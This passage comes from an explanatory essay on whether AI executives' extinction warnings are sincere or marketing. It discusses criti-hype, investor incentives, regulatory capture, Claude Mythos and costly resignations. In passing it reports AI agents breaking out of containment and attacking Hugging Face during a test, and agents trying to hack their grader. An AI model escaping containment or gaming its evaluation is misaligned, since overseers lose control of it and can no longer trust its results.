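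Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, finds no step credible in Geoffrey Hinton's argument that AI will become superintelligent. As Jordan summarised it for Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, scientists have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. They can then copy it at will and pool what the copies learn, and the resulting growth leads to superintelligence. But developers already copy models at will, and in ordinary training many copies of a model learn from different data and share the changes. A machine also doesn't have to work like a brain to think well. Only the last step, from pooled learning to superintelligence, is doubtful, and Jordan doesn't explain in the interview why it must fail.

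#### How the sceptics' own predictions have fared

Sceptics often complain that AI executives escape blame for failed forecasts, but some of their own forecasts have failed too. In January 2022 LeCun said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table. GPT-4 could answer questions of that sort the following year. Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Marcus wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024) that generative AI "will soon flame out", which it has not. In August 2025, after a disappointing launch of GPT-5, Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI didn't get much better, but it has become much better since then.

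More recent judgements have become outdated even faster. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) said in August that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Within weeks, AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted it as an alarm sign if AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites together, or if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Both have now happened, and Aaronson accuses some sceptics of simply choosing new signs.

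This charge does not fit Marcus well, because he wrote down some of his tests in advance. In 2024 he predicted that methods relying on formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. He also expected success from "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic. A language model working with Lean is a fair example. Late in 2024 he set ten challenges in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, to be judged at the end of 2027. They range from following the plot of a new film to writing a Pulitzer-worthy book. On 2 September, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of them.

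That score predates the autumn's mathematical results, and one of the ten tasks may already need reassessing. It requires AI to translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI has since produced very long checkable proofs of its own, though translating any proof it is given is a somewhat different task.

#### What would settle it

LeCun and Marcus both accept that AI is advancing quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so the dispute is now largely about how much work can be checked this way. The case for near-term superintelligence depends most on AI's ability to do AI research. Much of that research is checkable, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's errors or a new program runs faster. It is much harder to check whether they chose the right problem to work on. If the checkable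 part is enough to speed up research, AI could help find whatever it now lacks, including a world model if LeCun is right that it needs one.

Newport dismisses this possibility as a "warmed-over version" of an idea from the 1960s, but an idea's age is little evidence of whether it is true. Kaplan accepts that AI systems could improve themselves but objects that all such processes reach a limit. For example, a programmer can cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth, but can't make the page arrive before the user asks for it. There surely is a limit, but Kaplan's example gives no reason to think it is near human ability.

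Someone can also doubt language models without doubting AI in general. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative to them. If he is right that language models are a dead end and he quickly finds a way around it, human-level AI might arrive sooner than his remarks about Amodei suggest. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but he also called Coxon's account of the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*.

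The technical objection makes the clearest predictions of the four. If it is right, AI will continue to excel at mathematics and code but lag well behind in robotics, open-ended science and reliable factual writing. It would also mean that no language model will become a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, contrary to the AI Futures Project's current forecast. LeCun predicts that the industry will recognise the shift away from language models by early 2027, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*.

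### How fast institutions let AI in

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make an argument that does not depend on what AI lacks. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* they separate stages that people often run together:

- **Methods** are the underlying inventions, such as large language models, along with the general capabilities these provide.
- **Applications** are products that people build with those methods, such as a coding assistant or a program that reads medical scans.
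- **Adoption** is the decision by a person, a team or a firm to use an application. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, and it may require firms to reorganise and laws and habits to change.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and a breakthrough in methods doesn't remove the limits on the others. Narayanan and Kapoor note that factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power, because their owners first had to redesign their buildings and work processes around it. The two researchers expect AI to transform the economy over decades too. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

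*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) restates the thesis as a claim about causes, in which a long chain of events connects an improvement in AI to its effects on society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so governments and organisations have many chances to step in. Narayanan and Kapoor say this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power are outside the system and it could not remove them by redesigning itself. They also say the limits should be outside it, so their thesis is partly a recommendation and could fail if institutions choose to hand over control.

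Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "normal" to mean harmless or predictable. They note that some social effects of chatbots, such as the delusions people call "AI psychosis", had already surprised most observers. They also praise Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts of AI technology as "eerily accurate" and fault only his forecasts of its social effects, a criticism he accepted. They warn readers against treating the disappointment over GPT-5 as support for their view. By the same reasoning, the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute it.

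The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for them. It happened during a test, before any customer or regulator could intervene, so the harm came from development. They could reply that giving agents a route to the internet is a kind of deployment. But by that definition, an AI company can deploy a model internally overnight, and most of the institutions their argument relies on would not be involved.

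In AI research, too, a single frontier company invents the method, builds the application and adopts it. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in about fifteen months, much faster than electric power spread. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would hold such a company back mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for chips.

The diffusion thesis therefore conflicts with the case for near-term superintelligence mainly over what happens after superintelligence arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff and expect people to keep control of very capable systems for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI fills special economic zones with robot factories within about a year. If AI becomes superintelligent and economic growth, employment and military power barely change over the next few years, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been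 right about what they care about most.

### Whether anyone can ban what does not exist

Kaplan's article has the subtitle "You can't ban something that doesn't exist". He was answering Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, who had called for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. As a general rule, the subtitle is false. Britain banned the reproductive cloning of humans in 2001, when nobody had cloned one, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there. A warning about a future system also does not depend on the system already existing.

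Kaplan's stronger argument is that no test separates current AI from superintelligence and no one can tell which research leads there, so a ban would have to cover all advanced AI research, including work that might produce vaccines. Cloning is easier to ban because an embryo either is a clone or is not. Satellites could not enforce an AI ban by looking for large data centres, because those also stream films and process shopping orders.

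Lawmakers can use a measurable substitute, such as the computing power used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A rule like this will catch some harmless models, and it weakens as training needs less computing power. At Ho and colleagues' rate of one halving every eight months, a developer could match a banned model two years later with an eighth of the computing power, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. These are serious problems for a treaty, but they aren't evidence about whether superintelligence is near.

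People who warn about something that does not exist still need to give reasons to think that it could be built in the stated period and that the faults of present systems would carry over to it. Since Amodei considers the models of 2023 too weak for a pause to have been worthwhile, a sceptic can fairly ask why those of 2026 are strong enough for researchers to learn about superintelligence from them. Anyone who calls for action now also has to explain why waiting for better evidence would do too much harm.

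Physicists faced a similar problem before the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but for years he knew of no element in which one could work. In early 1939, after the discovery that uranium atoms split, teams in Paris and New York measured the neutrons released by each splitting and found more than one, as a chain reaction requires. When Albert Einstein signed a letter that August warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible, no bomb existed, but physicists had that measurement. The nearest equivalent for self-improving AI is the exponent r, which also has to exceed 1, but some published estimates are above 1 and others are below it.

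## The case that the warnings work as marketing

People who think the danger is unreal or remote usually explain AI companies' warnings by saying that fear is good for business. This accusation is older than the extinction statement of May 2023. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) describes critics who said that Elon Musk in particular raised the alarm to increase sales or win the technical race. Their reason was that he kept building AI despite his warnings.

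"Marketing" can refer to at least five effects here. A warning might impress customers, attract investors, bring in rules that hurt competitors, distract people from harm that AI already does, or make one company look safer than the rest. Each effect depends on a different audience, so evidence for one is of little use in judging the others.

### Criti-hype

Many critics use the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced in a 2021 essay. Jacobin quotes his definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". In criti-hype, a company makes an inflated promise about its technology, and a critic believes the promise and turns it into a threat. The critic's warning then spreads the company's claim to people who would not have trusted an advertisement.

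Social media provides an example. In the film *The Social Dilemma*, the campaigner Tristan Harris said that designers' decisions would give two billion people thoughts they had not intended to have. Vinsel objected that Harris had no evidence that designers could do this, according to Nirit Weiss-Blatt's 2023 Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. The journalist Joseph Bernstein similarly thought that alarm over online disinformation helped Facebook sell advertising, since advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

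Criti-hype can also lead lawmakers to regulate the wrong thing. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) contrasts "wishful worries" about a mythical version of a technology with the "actual agonies" that the real one causes. One example is emotion AI, software that is supposed to read people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which is a danger only if the software works very well. Campaigners redirected lawmakers to the harm it already does. Even software that works badly can harm job applicants if an employer rejects them based on its readings.

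Vinsel's term "criti-hype" fits outside critics who take a seller's claims on trust. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin, applies it to the sellers and their staff, which changes the accusation. Coxon spent three years training these models, so he was not just repeating a seller's marketing. His warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates what AI will be able to do, which is the point in dispute.

### Danger as proof of power

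*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) gives the clearest account of how a warning might impress customers. Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues that AI costs so much that investors will get their money back only if people let it into most of their working and private lives. People will do that only if they think it is extraordinarily capable. An AI that could wipe out civilisation must be capable, so "it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, and thinks the warnings can be "*both* alarmist and advertising".

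The weak step in this argument is the one from "AI is dangerous" to "AI is useful." A virus could kill millions of people and have no use in an office. Warnings about superintelligence partly avoid this problem because they attribute the danger to general intelligence, which is useful for almost anything. But someone who hears that AI deceives people and breaks into computers may hesitate to give it access to their email.

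Serazio's research suggests that the companies' marketing departments see this problem. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the commercials he cites, AI organises a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. The companies evidently expect helpfulness to sell better than menace in paid advertising. News coverage of the warnings, which costs the companies nothing, could still persuade people that AI is powerful.

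### Large stakes and large investments

Seymour focuses more on investors than on customers. He argues that a technology that might destroy everyone also looks like one that deserves a huge share of society's resources. The danger even becomes a reason to fund a particular company, because if conscientious people don't build the technology, reckless people will. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Paris Marx (2026) likewise thinks that stories of rogue AI agents generate press and impress investors.

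Warnings that an AI might kill everyone could still raise the value investors place on the company building it. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 1% chance of building an AI worth $10 trillion to its owners. That prospect is worth $100 billion. Warnings from the company's researchers then persuade the investor that the chance is really 3%, but that in one out of ten of those cases the AI kills everyone. The prospect is now worth $270 billion, because tripling the chance of building the AI adds far more value than the risk of extinction removes. The rest of humanity would bear almost all of the loss from extinction, and the company's share price doesn't include that loss.

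The financial columnist Matt Levine calls this "business negging", after the practice of attracting people by insulting them. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram quotes Levine's joke that Altman "got OpenAI to a $150 billion valuation" by saying that nobody should let the company build its product.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how such enthusiasm could last. Ordinary hype fades quickly because people soon see whether the product works. "Deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, so nobody can check them and investment continues. This describes many statements about AGI well, but not the warnings of 2026. Coxon named the end of the decade, and Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away. Investors will be able to check both dates fairly soon, unless the speakers change them.

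### Rules that burden competitors

Andrew Ng, who helped start the AI laboratory Google Brain, has made the same complaint for three years. In a statement to the US Senate in December 2023, he accused big companies of stoking fear to get regulation that would "pull up the ladder" and keep newcomers out. In September 2026 he said the industry was doing it again, and called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Ingram reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, has accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one firm in it, shapes rules to its own advantage.

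Rules can have this effect because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. A $5 million safety audit would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion a year, but half if it earns $10 million. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, could be hurt even more. They cannot monitor how people use their models or recall them, so a law that required either would effectively ban open models.

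Whether a rule favors large companies depends on how lawmakers write it. The European threshold of 10^25 training operations exempts most start-ups and covers the large companies that Ng accuses of wanting regulation. Ng's case also depends on the warnings being badly exaggerated, because a rule that suits large companies could still be worth having if the danger is serious. In 2023 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. Hubinger's estimate for a single decade is more than a million times as high.

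Ng sees the September warnings as a campaign, but Constantin objects that her outlet, The Next Web, found people imitating one another and no sign of coordination. She also notes that Ng wants regulators to put engineering risks ahead of loss of control, but the AI Act lists both in the same paragraph. Lawmakers can evidently deal with both, although Ng might reply that loss of control, which he considers imaginary, got into European law because the scare worked.

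### Attention drawn away from present harm

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing the harm AI already causes. She finds the timing suspicious, because the September warnings came while opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But the executives were responding to a public dispute that Coxon had started by resigning in order to accuse two of their companies.

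Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, made a similar argument in 2023. She called the warnings a diversion by people who had put large sums into AI companies, and doubted those who had switched from praising AI to fearing it. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the research institute Gebru founded, called that year's extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in the Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

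The argument assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Undark defends this assumption by arguing that money and attention are finite, and notes that the extinction statement itself called for the risk to be a global "priority". The assumption holds for a regulator with a fixed staff, but less clearly for the public, because people who start to worry about one danger from AI may become more willing to believe in others.

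### A reputation for safety

A company can also benefit by warning that AI is dangerous and then offering a more careful version. A bank choosing between two equally good models may prefer the one whose maker seems less likely to cause a disaster. A researcher who fears AI may want to work with people who share that fear. Weiss-Blatt thinks the prospect of building a superintelligence attracts both staff and investors.

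Altman has made the most pointed version of this accusation. In April 2026, he said fear-based marketing is probably the best way for a company to justify wanting "control of AI, just us, because we're the trustworthy people" (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Altman had an interest in saying this because he heads Anthropic's main competitor.

A warning helps a company in this way only if people believe the company differs from its competitors. Coxon's thread accused both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it probably harmed Anthropic's reputation for safety, even if it made Anthropic's models seem powerful.

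The five effects lead to different predictions:

| Supposed effect of the warnings | Who has to respond | What we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Showing off AI's power | Customers | People who hear the warnings rate AI as more capable and buy more of it |
| Raising money | Investors | Companies find it easier to raise money after prominent warnings |
| Burdening competitors | Lawmakers | Companies support rules that cost their competitors more, and lawmakers pass them |
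| Distracting from present harm | Press, public and regulators | Interest in present harm falls when interest in extinction rises |
| Looking safer than competitors | Staff and business customers | They choose the company that warns over an equally capable one that does not |

Critics need to commit to predictions like these. Otherwise they can call a company greedy for releasing a model and accuse it of advertising for holding one back, and nothing the company does could count as evidence against their view.

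### Whether anyone plans it

Ng, Sacks and Altman accuse companies of spreading fear on purpose. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and Serazio thinks their warnings help sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it. Proof of the speakers' sincerity would therefore weaken the case made by Ng, Sacks and Altman, but not the one made by Seymour, Serazio and Lennard.

Investors could produce a marketing effect without planning it, through their choice of whom to fund. Suppose a hundred founders honestly disagree about how important AI is, and investors back the ten who describe the highest stakes. Those ten will sound like salespeople, although none of them has changed what they say. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* reports that many investors also explicitly urge founders to paint the most ambitious picture they can. It suggests that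 people who hype a technology are often not lying but have stopped caring whether what they say is true, a possibility that arguments about sincerity tend to miss.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett (2026) looks for such an effect in two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He finds the same four moves in both. Each writer denies being a prophet while making prophecies, treats AGI as inevitable, admits some risks within an optimistic story, and implies that companies like his own are indispensable. Competitors have good reason to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the similarity comes partly from their companies' position and not only from strategy. Two essays are a small sample, and both are mainly hopeful. A marketing effect also depends on how readers react, which Barkett does not measure.

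Warnings can even help a competitor unintentionally. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that campaigners nominally independent of the companies helped convince Washington that language models would change the world. He thinks this may be partly why Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, pushed so hard for Anthropic's models to be available for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Amodei resisted, and OpenAI signed a contract instead.

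### The usual exhibits

#### GPT-2

Critics most often begin with GPT-2. OpenAI held it back in February 2019, then released it in four sizes, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the full 1.5 billion. Altman later acknowledged that the fears had been "misplaced", according to the BBC.

GPT-2 is poor evidence that fear attracts customers, because OpenAI had nothing to sell when it announced the model in February 2019. It was then a nonprofit and did not offer a commercial language model until 2020. GPT-2 is better evidence that fear attracts investors. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The publicity may have helped, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

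#### Altman's warnings in 2023

Weiss-Blatt collected many of Altman's remarks from early 2023 and concluded, "The paranoia is the marketing." Altman had said that the bad outcome would be "lights out for all of us". In a television interview the week OpenAI released GPT-4, he said people should be happy that the company was a little scared of its own technology. In May he told Congress that things could go "quite wrong", according to Scientific American.

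If the warnings are marketing, we would expect them in launch week. But journalists also ask for interviews that week, and in 2023 many of them asked about the dangers. Altman had also said much the same in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. According to the BBC, he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world but that people would build "great companies" first. He wasn't disinterested, since he was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, but he can't have been promoting ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet.

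#### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote on its page about the restricted launch, *Project Glasswing*, that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. It gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

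Altman compared this to telling people that you have built a bomb and then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. The $100 million was actually the value of the free use that Anthropic promised participants, though Anthropic also published prices of $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) the model reads and $125 per million it writes.

Others called the announcement a familiar trick. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, quotes the writer Brian Phillips, who considers "too dangerous to release" a standard move in the industry. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, wrote that "to a certain degree" he felt "we were played". He judged the model only incrementally better than its predecessors and noted that open models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified test. But he also thought the demonstration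 showed a need for better regulation and security. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* took the danger more seriously, partly because the model's hacking skill came from the kind of general improvements other companies were also making, not from special training.

Less than three months later, Anthropic released a public version called Fable 5, at twice the price of its Opus models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that it uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but passes risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker one. A company that had faked the alarm would have wanted to sell the model soon afterwards at a high price, but one that meant the warning might have done the same, since Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on building good enough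 safeguards. A better test is whether the safeguards stop people from doing what Anthropic feared. OpenAI now also reserves unrestricted access to its best hacking models for vetted users, which is a reason to be more skeptical of Altman's criticism.

Mythos supports the idea that warning about a model's danger advertises its power, because a company that wants to defend its software needs a tool that can find the flaws an attacker would exploit. It is weaker evidence that warnings of extinction work the same way, because Anthropic was warning about hacking, just as OpenAI had warned about spam and fake news in 2019. Of the examples usually cited, only Altman's remarks were about the end of humanity.

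### Objections to the argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the claim about distraction premise by premise. In their version, the argument begins with four supposed effects of talk about existential risk:

- hype and investment in AI increase;
- technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation;
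- AI companies frame the public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders concentrate their bills on future AI.

The other premise is that talk of existential risk, if it has these effects, distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and his co-authors ask whether each effect exists, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would distract anyone from that harm.

They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that warnings caused this, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. Executives are prominent in the debate, but executives have been prominent in debates about other industries too, and many academics and politicians also signed the extinction statement. The philosophers see little sign that companies steer discussion towards future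 risks. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Sundar Pichai called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. That same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They also reject the premise that connects these effects to distraction, because attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. They acknowledge some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from a model's training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Overall, they consider the distraction claim largely unsupported.

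The paper's analysis is careful, but it doesn't rule out the critics' view. ChatGPT may explain most but not all of the investment, and warnings could still attract money despite the lack of evidence that they do. Some of the examples are also dated, since Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risk in 2025. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. The paper also has little on customers, or on rules that burden competitors.

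Executives in other industries have usually played risks down, which is a problem for every version of the marketing theory. If fear sold products, tobacco companies would have had a reason to advertise that cigarettes were deadly, and oil companies that they were warming the planet, but they did not. Newport's *Dear AI Companies* accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", and one of his readers replied that the oil industry had concealed its harm and AI companies were exaggerating theirs, presumably with the same aim of attracting investment. That could be right, but it needs an explanation of why opposite methods would serve the same aim.

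Warnings about superintelligence may put off fewer customers than warnings about cigarettes, partly because of who gets hurt. A smoker can avoid most of the danger by not buying cigarettes, but someone who cancels a subscription to Claude is no safer from a superintelligence. Oil is a closer comparison, because climate change also harms people who never buy petrol. Oil companies still had good reason to keep quiet, since they feared regulation and lawsuits, and AI companies face both. But the oil companies' existing product was doing the damage, whereas AI companies warn mostly about systems they have not built yet. A customer can therefore believe those warnings and still pay for the current model.

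## The case that the warnings are sincere

Most of the evidence in this section suggests that the people who issue warnings about AI believe them, though nobody can be certain, and some critics claim that AI companies spread fear on purpose. Many of the people who issue the warnings spoke about the danger before they had a product, some wrote about it in emails they did not expect to see published, and a few gave up money over it.

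### Before there was anything to sell

Shane Legg wrote about superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, in 2010. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, warned that a superintelligent machine would have almost absolute power. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. He put the chance of badly made AI wiping out humanity within about a year of reaching human level at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

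NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* dates this interview to a year after DeepMind began. The company had no product yet but needed investors, so the thesis is the better evidence. Legg also gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, a forecast he told TIME he first made years before DeepMind existed.

Altman was blunter in two blog posts in early 2015, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that it might wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He thought it was probably decades away and wanted governments to regulate it. He thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts. OpenAI did not exist until that December, but Altman had a small stake in the subject by June, when he mentioned having invested in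 a company that did "AI safety research" (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*).

Altman seems to have toned down his warnings for the people best placed to regulate his company. If the warnings were marketing, they should have grown louder once he had something to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares note on their If Anyone Builds It web page *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but left out the threat he had described in 2015. He had not abandoned that view, since he signed the extinction statement the same month.

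Amodei's early writing is more technical. In June 2016, while working at Google, he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean the room, or shut off its own vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess. The second fault is an example of "reward hacking", and OpenAI's agents did something similar in 2026 when they tried to hack their grader. The paper is good evidence that Amodei worried about AI going wrong before he had a company to promote, but weak evidence that he feared extinction, because he and his co-authors deliberately avoided extreme scenarios.

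### People without an AI company to promote

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, but they disagree with him about the danger. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it. After Coxon's resignation, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction seemed a reasonable estimate, but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*). Bengio says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he wrote out the arguments partly for himself, because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

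Both men helped invent the methods they now fear, so the conclusion is unwelcome to them. Bengio has some interest in being heard, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that raises money to develop safer AI, but neither man needs the public to be impressed by ChatGPT or Claude.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of fear-mongering by pointing out that they were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before today's AI companies existed. They say they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also say they advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against scaling up AI. We have only their word for these conversations, but Yudkowsky's published warnings go back to the 2000s.

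*If Anyone Builds It* also argues that executives' motives aren't evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. It concedes that AI executives are sometimes two-faced, but objects to concluding from "the heads of these labs are liars" that AI could not be a severe threat. As an example of someone with no corporate incentive, it cites Lina Khan, who in 2023, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15% and presented this as the optimistic view.

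Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and their research institute depends on donors who take the danger seriously. But they want governments to stop AI companies from building superintelligence at all, so their warnings are unlikely to be marketing for those companies.

### What the founders wrote in private

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, told the philosopher Huw Price in a taxi in Copenhagen that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price tells the story on the website of CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that the two men helped to found. Tallinn has invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, but a remark to one person in a taxi would have had little marketing value.

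Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made far more private material public. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying the charitable purpose for which he had donated about $38 million. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI after a three-week trial in 2026, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He had decided the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Altman had a reason to sound worried, because he wanted Musk's support and Musk had already compared developing AI to summoning a demon. But Altman had published the same fear on his blog a few months earlier.

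Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI should put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He made this point in a list of ways to keep the "moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. He apparently saw safety as both a matter of survival and an advantage over competitors. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote that sharing all of its science was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", but that it would make sense to share less as AI got closer. In these emails, the founders considered their public image and how openness would benefit OpenAI, but they described the danger of AI largely as they did in public.

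Brockman's personal notes are less flattering. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. According to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), Brockman then wrote that if they turned it into a kind of for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman valued his stake at almost $30 billion when he testified in May.

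The notes show that Brockman wanted to be rich, which is a good reason to treat his assurances with care, but they don't show that he thought AI was safe. Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for a note in which he said the danger was a pretense, but the note they emphasized was about money.

### What it costs to leave

Anyone can claim to believe something, so people often look for a costly signal, an act that shows belief because someone without the belief would lose too much by doing it. Suppose an employee would lose $1.5 million in stock by resigning in protest. Quartz reports that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged that much per employee in 2025. Suppose also that anyone who resigns this way gets publicity and perhaps new job offers, together worth $0.5 million. Someone who really believes that the company might kill everyone also gets to stop helping it and start warning people, which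 we can suppose they value at $2 million.

- **A believer** gains $0.5 million + $2 million − $1.5 million = $1 million by leaving.
- **A pretender** gains $0.5 million − $1.5 million, which is a loss of $1 million, and so stays.

In this example, only a believer would resign. But if leaving cost just $0.3 million, a pretender would still end up $0.2 million better off, so we would learn little from a resignation. If leaving cost more than $2.5 million, even the believer would stay, so an employee who keeps a well-paid job may be just as frightened as one who quits.

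#### Daniel Kokotajlo

The best-documented case is Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024 and later co-wrote *AI 2027*. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who saw the document, wrote in an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that it forbade them even to acknowledge that it existed, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned).

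Kokotajlo refused to sign. He was prepared to lose all his vested equity, which was worth about $1.7 million and made up the vast majority of his net worth, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. He thought there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. After leaving, he wrote online that he had wanted to remain able to criticise the company, and that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

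OpenAI later said that it had never taken back vested equity and never would, so Kokotajlo risked the $1.7 million but probably did not lose it. This hardly weakens the evidence that he was sincere, because he thought the money was at stake when he made his decision. His forecasts have since made him well known, but he could not have counted on that, and he said at the time that the prospect of media attention scared him a bit.

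#### Those who left in 2026

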